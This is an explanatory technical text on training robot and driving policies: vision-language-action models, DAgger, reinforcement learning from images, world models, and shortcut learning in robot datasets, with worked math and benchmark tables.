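Robot developers often start from a network trained on images and text from the web. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, adapts such a network to output movements. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the first VLA was RT-2 in 2023, which wrote robot actions as text tokens so it could produce movements the same way it produced sentences. The largest version produced only one to three actions per second.

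A more recent example is π0.7 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe in detail. Its inputs are:

- images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with up to six earlier frames from each
- the robot's joint positions
- a task in words, such as "clean the kitchen", and the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door"
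- optionally, generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later
- labels for the desired speed and quality of the movement

The labels let the developers train on poor demonstrations and failed attempts as well as good ones. Each training recording has labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the developers use the trained model, they set the labels to grade 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding by gradually adding recordings of lower quality. The model trained with labels kept improving, while the one trained without them could get worse.

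The images and text pass through a pretrained model with four billion weights. A smaller network with 860 million weights, the action expert, uses the resulting features to compute a chunk of 50 consecutive actions. Most of the company's robots run at 50 actions per second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these actions before it switches to a new chunk. Kadam and Parsa note that chunking reduces the build-up of errors. However, chunking also means the robot may go up to half a second without responding to a new image.

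The action expert generates a chunk by flow matching. In the method's common form, training takes an expert's chunk A and a chunk of random numbers Z, and mixes them in some proportion s between 0 and 1:

A_s = sA + (1 − s)Z

The network receives this mixture, along with s and the features of the scene, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the expert's actions:

ℓ = ‖v_θ(A_s, s, o) − (A − Z)‖²

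In use, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves the numbers a short way in the predicted direction. π0.7 takes five of these steps per chunk. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so if people pick up a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim, the model can reproduce either grip instead of reaching for a point in between. DrivoR solves the same problem by making multiple proposals.

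### What pretraining contributes

The effect of pretraining is easiest to see in DrivoR, because Kirby and colleagues changed only the initial weights of the image encoder. The system scored 70.1 when the encoder started from random weights and 90.0 when it started from the weights of DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. The general visual features still needed some adjustment, since the score was only 84.4 when the group kept the DINOv2 weights fixed and trained just the registers and decoders.

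For robots, the benefit depends on the kind of data. Kadam and Parsa report an experiment with π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, in which the developers removed parts of the training mixture. Data from other robots and other environments was important for performance in unseen homes. Web data mainly helped with objects that did not appear in the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. But the experiment does not measure the full effect of web data, because the model started from a network already trained on web images and text.

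In π0.7, web data also helps through the pictures generated by a separate image model. These pictures improved performance on unusual requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. They were critical when Ai and colleagues asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because the training data they had collected showed only the opposite. A picture of the desired result apparently helped the robot avoid repeating what it had learned from that data.

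### Robots in homes they have not seen

Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some VLAs with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so tests in unfamiliar homes are more informative than simulated tasks. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot received sequences of three to six instructions, such as to tidy items or clean up a spill, and followed far more of them correctly than the company's earlier models did. Across all the experiments, success rates often exceeded 90% for tasks seen in training and were 60–80% for tasks that were unseen or new to a particular robot.

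It is hard to say how new these tasks were. In one, the robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but only when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included a different robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they cannot definitively separate seen from unseen tasks. Physical Intelligence's commercial service, which the company describes in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), still relies on customers uploading their own data and fine-tuning a model for their application.

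Figure, which builds humanoid robots, set a stricter criterion for success in its test of Helix 2.5. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company had collected no data in these homes and used objects that were not in the task training. It gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Levi's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*.

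Unlike most VLAs, Helix 2.5 did not start from an image-and-text model. Figure trained it from random weights on videos of people doing everyday things, which participants record with a smartphone app or wearable cameras, and then fine-tuned it on the three tasks. A network with the same design and task data but no training on the videos succeeded in only about 9% of attempts. Since nothing else differed, this is good evidence that human video helped the robot in unfamiliar homes. But these are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer-reviewed. They also cannot be compared with the results for π0.7, because the two companies used different tasks and definitions of success.

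### What images add to a hand-built state

A policy that learns from images does not need a fixed list of categories, and it can use cues that nobody has labeled, such as a pedestrian's turned head or the way a towel bunches up before it slips.

Behavior cloning can also use more data. Training a planner on a hand-built state requires someone to supply every variable for every scene, either by hand or with a perception program. In behavior cloning, the recording already contains the training target, which is what the driver did next. A fleet of customers' cars can therefore supply training examples without anyone drawing boxes around the road users. DrivoR learns to generate proposals this way, although its scorer still needs an oracle with positions and a map.

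The largest robot datasets have grown accordingly. Kadam and Parsa trace their growth from about 130,000 recorded episodes for RT-1 in 2022 to about 10,000 hours for π0 in 2024. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 adds 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view. Video of people contains no robot commands, so developers have to extract the movements another way. One method is to train a network to describe the change between two frames in a short code, then train a small decoder to translate these codes into a particular robot's movements.

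### Why small errors compound

Once a cloned policy drives by itself, a small mistake can take it into situations that the expert never recorded, where it is more likely to make another. Chen and colleagues call this problem covariate shift. It can occur even on the street where the expert recorded the data.

A simple worst case shows how quickly the number of mistakes can grow. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert has shown. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into unfamiliar situations, and the policy makes a mistake at every later step.

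If the first mistake comes at step t, the total cost is T − t + 1, since that step and all later steps count. The probability that the first mistake comes at exactly step t is at most ε. The expected cost is therefore at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

T is squared because a longer drive gives the policy more opportunities for a first mistake and leaves more time for each mistake to do damage. If the policy recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected cost would be only εT.

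With ε = 0.0001, the difference is as follows:

| Steps T | Immediate recovery, εT | No recovery, εT² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

Over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions per second, the bound is 1 instead of 0.01. The exact sum is about 0.5, which εT² rounds up.

These are upper limits, and a real policy usually falls somewhere in between. A car that has drifted slightly can often steer back because the road still looks familiar enough to the policy. If recovery takes k steps on average, the cost is roughly εkT, which grows linearly with the length of the drive. The policy's ability to recover from mistakes is therefore the important quantity, and its average error on the expert's recordings does not measure this.

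The second version of NAVSIM tests something close to this. It starts the planner first from a recorded position and then from shifted or rotated positions, with computer-generated images of the view. DrivoR's lane-keeping score, out of 100, fell from 94.0 to 50.1. Löwens and colleagues report that the score of a planner with exact knowledge of the scene also fell, from 99.3 to 74.2, so part of DrivoR's drop reflects the difficulty of the new positions. The rest may come from a lack of practice at recovering, flaws in the generated images, or both.

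### Collecting corrections with DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", adds the missing situations to the training data. It works in rounds:

1. Engineers train a first policy on the expert's recordings.
2. They let the policy act, sometimes with the expert taking some of the actions in early rounds, and record the observations it encounters.
3. The expert labels each of these observations with the action they would have taken there.
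4. The engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train the policy again and return to step 2.

If the policy drifts toward the kerb, the next round of data includes images from near the kerb, paired with the steering that leads back to the lane. The policy may still make mistakes, but it learns to recover from the ones it tends to make.

DAgger's bound grows linearly with T on one main condition, which is that the expert can repair a single mistake cheaply. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Now compare a drive in which the policy acts for t steps before the expert takes over with one in which it acts for t + 1 steps. They differ in a single decision. The policy gets that decision wrong with probability ε, and the mistake adds at most u to the cost. Going from a drive entirely by the expert to one entirely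 by the policy takes T such changes, so the total extra cost is at most

uεT

With u = 1 and the earlier values, this gives 0.01.

In this formula, ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches. It may well be higher than the error rate on the expert's recordings, because the data now includes awkward positions. Even if ε rises tenfold to 0.001, the bound is 0.1, still a tenth of the worst case for behavior cloning. The guarantee also requires enough rounds of training and a network that can fit all the collected examples well.

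The condition on u can fail when one mistake can spoil the rest of the task. A car that is slightly off center is easy to steer back, but no expert can undo a collision with a pedestrian or, for a robot, the spill from a full glass it has knocked over. In such tasks, u can be as large as T, and uεT becomes εT² again.

Collecting the labels on a public road is also awkward, because somebody has to let an imperfect policy make mistakes, and a safety driver would have to indicate the right steering while the car does something else. A simulator makes this much easier because a program with privileged information, such as the exact positions of all road users, can act as the expert. Chen and colleagues list several driving systems that use DAgger, and Kadam and Parsa give the robot navigation model StreamVLN as another example.

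Developers working with real robots often let a person take over when something goes wrong, then add the correction to the training data. The data for π0.7 includes such interventions. They are easier to collect than DAgger's labels, but they cover only the moments after the person has taken control. If the person steps in late, the recording shows how to recover but not what the policy should have done earlier to avoid the problem.

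## Learning from rewards and from predicted images

Behavior cloning and DAgger need an expert to supply the right action. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward that scores what happened, so a policy can discover actions that nobody demonstrated. But when the input is a camera image, the same reward has to train both the encoder and the layers that choose an action from its features.

### How a reward trains an encoder

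Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. It receives a reward of 1 when the drawer comes open and 0 at every other step. A widely used method called soft actor-critic works as follows:

1. The policy receives an image o and selects an action a, with some randomness so that it tries different things.
2. The computer stores the image, the action, the reward r and the next image o′.
3. A second network, the value function Q(o, a), estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from taking action a at image o. Training corrects these estimates using the stored steps.
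4. Training shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimated values, and the cycle repeats.

The correction in step 3 minimizes

ℓ = (Q(o, a) − [r + γV̄(o′)])²

V̄(o′) is the estimated value of the next image. It comes from a slowly changing copy of the value function and includes a small bonus for keeping the actions varied. The bracket is a slightly better estimate than Q(o, a) because it contains one reward the robot actually received. If Q(o, a) is 0.3, r is 0, γ is 0.99 and V̄(o′) is 0.5, the bracket equals 0.495, and training raises Q(o, a) toward it. The error also passes back into the encoder, which gradually learns features that help predict value.

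At first, the arm never opens the drawer. Every reward is 0, and if the value estimates are also close to 0, the two sides of the formula agree whatever the image shows. The encoder then learns almost nothing about which pixels belong to the drawer. After the first success, only the final step has a reward. The value of the image one step earlier rises to about 0.99, the one before it to about 0.98, and so on, but these values spread backward correctly only if the encoder can already tell the images apart.

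Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) say in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* that training a large encoder on such a scarce signal is inefficient and likely to end in a poor solution. In their experiments, each input was three color images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers, and the agent received only one reward per step. In behavior cloning, every image comes with a correct action.

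### The same tasks from images and from state

Yarats and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance on simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. They trained soft actor-critic once on the exact joint positions and speeds and once on images, with the same number of practice episodes. The highest possible score is 1,000. The last column shows scores for PlaNet, which also learns from images but trains its encoder to predict what comes next.

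| Task | State | Images | Images, PlaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin a finger-like toy | 945 | 645 | 659 |
| Walk | 974 | 33 | 949 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 981 | 593 | 861 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 860 | 758 | 802 |
| Reach a target | 953 | 121 | 949 |
| Run | 836 | 366 | 701 |
| Average | 925 | 419 | 820 |

The images contained the necessary information, since PlaNet learned to walk almost as well from images as soft actor-critic did from the state. The main difficulty was training the encoder. Yarats and colleagues therefore added a decoder, a network that rebuilds the image from the encoder's features, so that every image provides a training signal even when the reward is 0.

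Other methods narrowed the gap without reconstructing images. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) trained on altered copies of each image and matched learning from state on several tasks. *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020) trained the features to carry information about the future. On most tasks, its agent did about as well as one trained on state, and on two it did better. It took longer to learn to catch a ball in a cup, which seems to depend on knowing the exact current state.

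Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) made the most complete comparison in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, training their method DreamerV3 both from state and from images. Over the 18 tasks common to both tests, its scores average 754 from state and 794 from images. The image-based agent had a million steps of practice and the state-based agent only 500,000, so learning from images may still be slower. But the large gap of 2019 is gone, at least in simulated scenes with plain backgrounds where the image shows nearly everything that matters.

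### Teachers that see the exact state

Developers can also avoid the problem by training in two stages. They first train a teacher in a simulator on privileged information, then train a student that receives only camera images to copy the teacher's actions, for example with DAgger. The student's encoder gets a full action as its target at each step instead of an occasional reward.

*Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on training the open-source driving system openpilot in reconstructed scenes, cites several driving systems of this kind, including *Learning by Cheating* (2019).

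The method fails when the teacher acts on something the student cannot see. Suppose the van at the junction completely hides the space behind it. In 5% of the simulated approaches a pedestrian is about to step out, so the teacher brakes at 4 m/s². In the other 95% it keeps its speed. The student receives the same image in both cases. If training minimizes the squared error, the student learns the average of the teacher's actions for that image:

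E[teacher's action | o] = 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.2 m/s²

With the squared error, the student learns the mean of the teacher's actions, which is barely noticeable braking. With the absolute error, it learns the median, which is not to brake at all. A driver who cannot see behind the van should slow down until the view opens up, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never needs a better view. More examples do not help, and neither does letting the student propose several paths, because the actions it copies don't include a cautious approach. The student may also learn to brake for an irrelevant detail that happened to accompany hidden pedestrians in the simulator.

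One remedy is to withhold from the teacher any information the student's cameras could not capture. The teacher then has to learn caution, which makes it harder to train but gives the student useful behavior to copy. *Lao Siji* also cites *LEAD* (2026), whose subtitle describes the aim as "minimizing learner–expert asymmetry".

### Practicing inside a world model

A world model is a learned network that predicts future observations or features from the present ones and a chosen action. With a good one, a policy can practice without touching the real drawer or approaching a real pedestrian. DreamerV3 trains the world model and the policy together:

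1. **Encode.** The encoder turns the image oₜ into features zₜ. A memory hₜ carries information forward from earlier steps.
2. **Predict.** The model updates the memory from the latest features and action, hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, zₜ, aₜ). From this memory alone, it predicts the next features before the next image arrives.
3. **Correct.** When the image arrives, training compares the prediction with the features that the encoder actually produces. It also trains the model to predict the reward and to rebuild the image.
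4. **Practice.** Starting from the features of a stored image, the policy selects an action, the model predicts the next features and reward, and the policy selects again. This continues for 15 steps without producing any images.
5. **Improve.** Training makes actions more likely if they led to higher predicted returns than expected.
6. **Act.** The policy then acts in the real environment, and the new images and rewards go into the store.

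The loss for the world model has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred is small when the model can use the features to rebuild the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. L_dyn moves the predicted features toward the encoded ones, and L_rep moves the encoded features toward what the model can predict. L_rep has a low weight because an encoder could make its features trivial to predict by discarding everything in the image. Hafner and colleagues also switch off L_dyn and L_rep when the mismatch between predicted and encoded features is small.

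Fifteen steps rarely reach the end of a task, so another network, the critic, estimates the reward that comes afterward. In its simplest form, the return from a practice run is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₅ + γ¹⁵v

where v is the critic's estimate at the last step. DreamerV3 blends sums of this kind over different lengths. With its γ of 0.997, γ¹⁵ is about 0.96, so an error in the critic's estimate counts almost in full.

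Hafner and colleagues tested which prediction errors help a model learn useful features. They kept errors in predicting reward and value from shaping the features in one version, and errors in reconstructing images in another. Performance depended mainly on learning from image reconstruction, which fits the earlier finding that reward alone trains an encoder poorly.

The method can also learn from rare rewards. In the video game Minecraft, a player has to collect 11 other items before obtaining a diamond, and DreamerV3 received only a reward for each new item and tiny ones for gaining or losing health. All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples. At the end of training, however, they still found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. They also received exact counts of the items they held, in addition to images.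 *Driving into the Future* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer learned movement and object-handling tasks directly on four physical robots.

### Training a robot on generated video

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a vision-language-action model pretrained on demonstrations. The model's policy acts inside a world model that generates video and needs only a starting picture and a written instruction. The policy selects actions, the world model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy uses those frames to select its next actions, for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a general image-and-text model, then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

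The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.46, so each success gets a score of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group provides no signal, so training skips it. The starting policy therefore has to succeed at least occasionally.

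Sharma and colleagues tested the result on real robot arms, with 50 attempts per task. They compared it with the starting policy and with one trained by reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Conventional simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
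| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The result is more impressive because the conventional simulator contained copies of these four test scenes, while the world model's training did not include the tasks. Another version of the policy only imitated the generated attempts that GPT-4o judged successful, and its average success rate was 29%, about the same as with demonstrations alone. So most of the gain seems to have come from trial and error inside the world model.

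But four tasks are not much evidence of general skill. When Sharma and colleagues gave the policy extra practice starting from a picture of the test scene, it closed the drawer in every attempt but generally got worse at the other tasks.

### A world model behind a driving product

Comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, uses a world model to teach steering without a reward. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a video generator with 500 million weights, trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings of human driving. Training runs in a closed loop, in which openpilot's policy chooses how to steer and the world model generates the camera image that should result.

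The training also needs a correct action for each generated image. The plan model, which is part of the world model, supplies this action using a one-second clip from later in the same recorded drive. If the simulated car has drifted to the left, the plan model computes a path that leads back to where the human driver ended up. The policy, which sees only the past, learns to predict the action that starts this path.

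This teacher can have information that the student lacks, such as that the driver is about to change lanes. Goff and colleagues therefore give the policy an explicit signal before a lane change, both in training and on the road. Without it, the policy would have to infer the driver's intention from images that look the same whether or not a lane change is coming.

They compared three versions of the policy. The first learned from recordings alone, as in behavior cloning. The second practiced in an older type of simulator that shifts the pixels of a recorded image to show the view from a slightly different position. The third practiced in the world model. The closed-loop tests took place in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator:

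| Test | Recordings only | Shifted images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open-loop path error (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest open-loop error drove by far the worst. This is strong evidence that practice at recovering from mistakes matters more than a slightly closer match to recorded driving. It is weaker evidence for world models, because shifted images worked just as well in these tests.

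Comma.ai then gave both practiced policies to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. Drivers had the system switched on for 52% of the distance over 40,026 trips with the policy from the world model, and for 48% over 47,047 trips with the other. These figures show that people found the steering useful enough to leave on, but they don't measure safety, and they also depend on where and when people drive. The learned policy controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control with radar handled speed and the driver had to supervise.

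Other developers are adding rewards to this approach. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a design that takes an existing driving network, adds outputs for reinforcement learning, and trains it further inside a world model.

### Exploiting the model's errors

A policy that practices in a simulator learns whatever works there, including tricks that depend on the simulator's flaws. Goff and colleagues found an example in the shifted images, which became more smeared and distorted as the simulated car strayed further from the recorded path. The policy learned to steer by using these distortions, which showed which way the car had drifted but don't appear in real camera images.

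To remedy this, they added random noise to the encoder's features during training. The noise limited the features to roughly 700 bits per image, which leaves less capacity to encode faint distortions in addition to the road. World models avoid some defects of shifted images but have others. When Goff and colleagues moved the simulated car half a meter sideways, the generated video showed a somewhat smaller shift, so it would understate a policy's errors.

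Reinforcement learning makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for high predicted rewards. Suppose 100 action sequences are equally good, and the model's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will on average be about 2.5 too high, and training will push the policy toward that sequence even though it is no better than the others. Sharma and colleagues warn that a robot policy could exploit "hallucinated physics", such as an object that sticks to the gripper only in the generated video. GPT-4o's judgments are another source of false rewards.

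Sharma and colleagues report that training with extra objects in view, new instructions or more tasks raised success from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but they tested the policies in the same world model used for training. A policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors would also score well there, so the results on real arms are more convincing.

Errors also accumulate, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If every step enlarges an error by 10%, the error is about four times as large after 15 steps. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIGOR* that an unfamiliar background or camera angle can start this process by distorting the encoder's first output. Short practice runs that begin from real images limit these errors, as does new data. Sharma and colleagues collected about 100 real attempts per task and retrained the world model on them. After further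 practice in the updated model, the policy closed the drawer in 95% of real attempts, up from 62%.

### Predicting images and choosing actions

A world model can predict images very well and still be a poor basis for choosing actions. The loss for reconstructing images usually weights every pixel equally. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a tree might cover 2,000 pixels and the visible part of a pedestrian 20. Predicting the leaves slightly better can then reduce the loss more than getting the pedestrian right, although only the pedestrian should affect braking. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch, because training improves the model at something other than the task.

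Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, tested this by adding moving backgrounds, color changes and camera shifts to six of the simulated tasks. DreamerV3 scored 277 on average, while their method, which replaces image rebuilding with a loss based on rewards and future features, scored 701. The two systems also differ in other ways, but putting image rebuilding back into their network lowered its average to 417.

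They also examined what the features represent. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, they took the features of one image and looked for the most similar features from other episodes. DreamerV3 had used much of its capacity to represent the room, so 41% of its matches had the same background, compared with 8% for their method and about 1% expected by chance.

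This did not necessarily make it worse at the task. A DreamerV3 network with 10.5 million weights did at least as well as the 3.3-million-weight alternative at lifting the cube and turning a faucet. A version with only 0.7 million weights did much worse at both. The larger network apparently has enough capacity to represent the background as well as the cube. Rebuilding images therefore harms performance most when the network is small or the background keeps changing.

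Some world models never rebuild images at all. TD-MPC2, the method on which *VIGOR* builds, compares features directly:

ℓ = ‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

where d predicts the next features from the present ones and the action. An encoder could make this loss zero by giving every image the same features, so TD-MPC2 also trains them to predict rewards and values. That removes the pressure to describe leaves, but it makes the features depend more on the reward, which may be rare or may go together with something irrelevant. Freed and colleagues acknowledge another cost of tying features to a reward: details that one task does not need may be essential for the next, so the encoder has to learn again whenever the reward changes.

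## How an irrelevant feature comes to control the action

The training loss does not depend on why an image is paired with braking, so a network can reduce its error by responding to anything that usually appears when the driver brakes, such as a row of shops behind a crossing.

### Definition

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, write the task-relevant factors in a scene as u and the irrelevant ones as v, so the observation is o = g(u, v). The right action y depends on u alone:

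p(y | u, v) = p(y | u)

A shortcut becomes available when u and v are dependent in the training data:

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) p_train(v)

Since y depends on u, v then usually helps predict y too. A policy relies on this shortcut if changing v alone can change its action, but it may also ignore a shortcut in the data. To check whether a policy relies on the shortcut, a tester has to change v while keeping u the same, which is rarely possible with recorded drives.

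The dependence between two features often comes from a common cause that the cameras don't record. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of brightness and traffic. The sun and people's daily routines make streets bright and busy at the same hours, although daylight doesn't produce traffic. A policy that has learned to expect empty roads in the dark may fail when a special event fills them at night.

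### A worked example

Suppose a policy has to decide whether to brake at a crossing. In the town used for the training drives, people mostly cross in front of the shops, so the background predicts the right action in 95% of scenes. The pedestrians are often half hidden, and the network can read their movements correctly in only 92% of scenes. In another town, people cross beside the park, and the background predicts the right action in only 10% of scenes.

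| Cue the policy follows | Errors in the training town | Errors in the other town |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 90% |
| Pedestrian | 8% | 8% |

The policy that follows the background is better at home, and a test on new recordings from the same town would favor it.

Using both cues does not help here. If their errors are independent, the background is right and the pedestrian reading wrong in 0.95 × 0.08 = 7.6% of scenes, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.92 = 4.6%. A learner trained to minimize errors will therefore follow the background whenever the two disagree, and so make the same decisions as a policy that ignores the pedestrian.

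A small amount of data from the other town changes this. If a fraction q of the training scenes comes from there, the background matches the right action in 0.95 − 0.85q of all scenes. Once q exceeds about 3.5%, that share falls below 92% and the pedestrian becomes the better cue. However, the example assumes that the network can already detect both cues, and in practice one is often much easier to learn.

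### Why training favors some cues

Even when two cues are equally reliable, training can favor the one that varies more. Take a linear policy that predicts w₁u + w₂v, where the right action y is +1 or −1. In training, u always equals y and v always equals 3y, so either cue would be enough. Training starts with both weights at zero and minimizes the squared error. The initial gradients are

−2E[yu] = −2 and −2E[yv] = −6

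The weight on v therefore grows three times as fast. Training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. These weights give the right answer on every training example, with v supplying 0.9 of the output and u supplying 0.1. If v later has the opposite sign, the output for y = 1 is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the policy takes the wrong action although u is still correct.

Xing and colleagues derive the general version, in which the initial gradient for each factor is proportional to its covariance with the action. Moving two groups of camera views further apart therefore increases the gradient for viewpoint by about the same proportion. They use this to explain why robot policies may follow the image and ignore the instruction. In the robot data they studied, images from different sources lay far apart, while the instructions were fairly similar. But the analysis covers only the start of training in a linear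 model that receives u and v directly. A deep network builds its own features and can change their scale.

A network may also rely on an irrelevant feature because it is simpler to learn. Xing and colleagues cite earlier findings that neural networks learn simple patterns first. A different camera angle changes nearly every pixel, whereas finding the object that an instruction refers to requires combining words with a small part of the image. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that visual shortcuts consistently enter a VLA's action features in its early layers. Later layers use the instruction to correct them, but how well depends on the pretrained model.

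The instruction may also add very little in training. *APT* (2026) gives a short bound for this case. Let H(x | y) be the uncertainty about x, in bits, that remains once y is known. Then

0 ≤ H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The middle expression is the most that the instruction can reduce the training loss. If 99% of the recordings of one kitchen have the same instruction and the rest share one other, the right-hand side is only 0.08 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore has a training loss at most 0.08 bits higher, and it is simpler to learn. *LangForce* (2026) calls this reliance on the image the "vision shortcut".

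A policy can also respond to instructions without connecting them properly to what the camera shows. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this by rearranging red and blue objects. During training, the word "red" went with a downward movement. In some tests the red object was at the top, so the learned movement led away from it. The policies' accuracy consistently differed from the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that the words affected them, but accuracy varied greatly between arrangements.

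### Observational overfitting

An irrelevant feature can even contain enough information to solve every training example. For example, in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where it earned rewards for moving right, and tested it on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agent's decisions highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, because the time correlated with the agent's progress through a level.

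Song and colleagues also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached the same training reward of 5,000. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Covering it helped because the timer was useful only in levels the agent had already played. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backward as the character runs forward.

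They call this observational overfitting: the policy fits features of the observations that have nothing to do with how the environment works. To study it separately, they kept the task fixed and changed only how each level displayed the state:

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f gives the part of the display that is the same in every level, g_θ gives a part that changes with the level θ, and h combines the two. Both parts contain the state, but what a policy learns about g_θ in one level is useless in the next.

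In a linear control task with a single step, the policy with the smallest weights that fits m training levels draws a share m/(m + 1) of its response from the part of the input common to all levels, and the remaining 1/(m + 1) from the part specific to the level. In a training level the two add up to the correct action. In a new level the specific part no longer helps, so the response is on average half the correct size after one training level and 90% after nine. Random starting weights add a further error, because training never corrects weights that have no effect on the training levels.

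In another linear control task, Song and colleagues showed networks only the irrelevant part of the observation. A small standard network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, while a deeper network could not memorize even two, despite having more weights. Depth and network design therefore affect which cues a policy learns, although the deeper network still needs varied data to tell the relevant part from the rest.

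### Datasets collected in separate places

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own robots, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. In a widely used selection of 27 sub-datasets, the images within each sub-dataset varied far less than those in ordinary image collections, and the sub-datasets barely overlapped. Of about 182,000 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

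To see how this creates shortcuts, consider two sub-datasets that contribute equally to the training data. Let u be the task and v the camera viewpoint, and assume that

- no task and no viewpoint appears in both sub-datasets
- within each sub-dataset, task and viewpoint are independent.

Which sub-dataset an example comes from is then one bit of information, and either the task or the viewpoint reveals it. The total uncertainty about each is this bit plus the average uncertainty within the sub-datasets:

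H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2
H(v) = 1 + [H(v₁) + H(v₂)]/2

Inside a sub-dataset, the viewpoint reveals nothing more about the task. The mutual information I(u, v), which measures how much one reveals about the other, is therefore exactly one bit. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of H(u) and H(v). With C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), this gives

2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

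| C, in bits | Equally common tasks and viewpoints in each sub-dataset | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of each | 1 |
| 8 | 4 of each | 0.33 |
| 16 | 16 of each | 0.2 |

More variety lowers the score, but the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset perfectly in every row. The viewpoint alone determines the task when each sub-dataset has only one, but when each has sixteen, it only narrows 32 tasks down to 16, and the policy has to use the instruction or the objects to choose among them.

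The formula also counts variety in tasks and variety in viewpoints equally, although the two are not interchangeable. If each sub-dataset has one task and sixteen viewpoints, C is 8 and the score is again 0.33, yet the viewpoint still determines the task completely. Extra viewpoints may make that shortcut harder to learn, but this would have to be tested experimentally.

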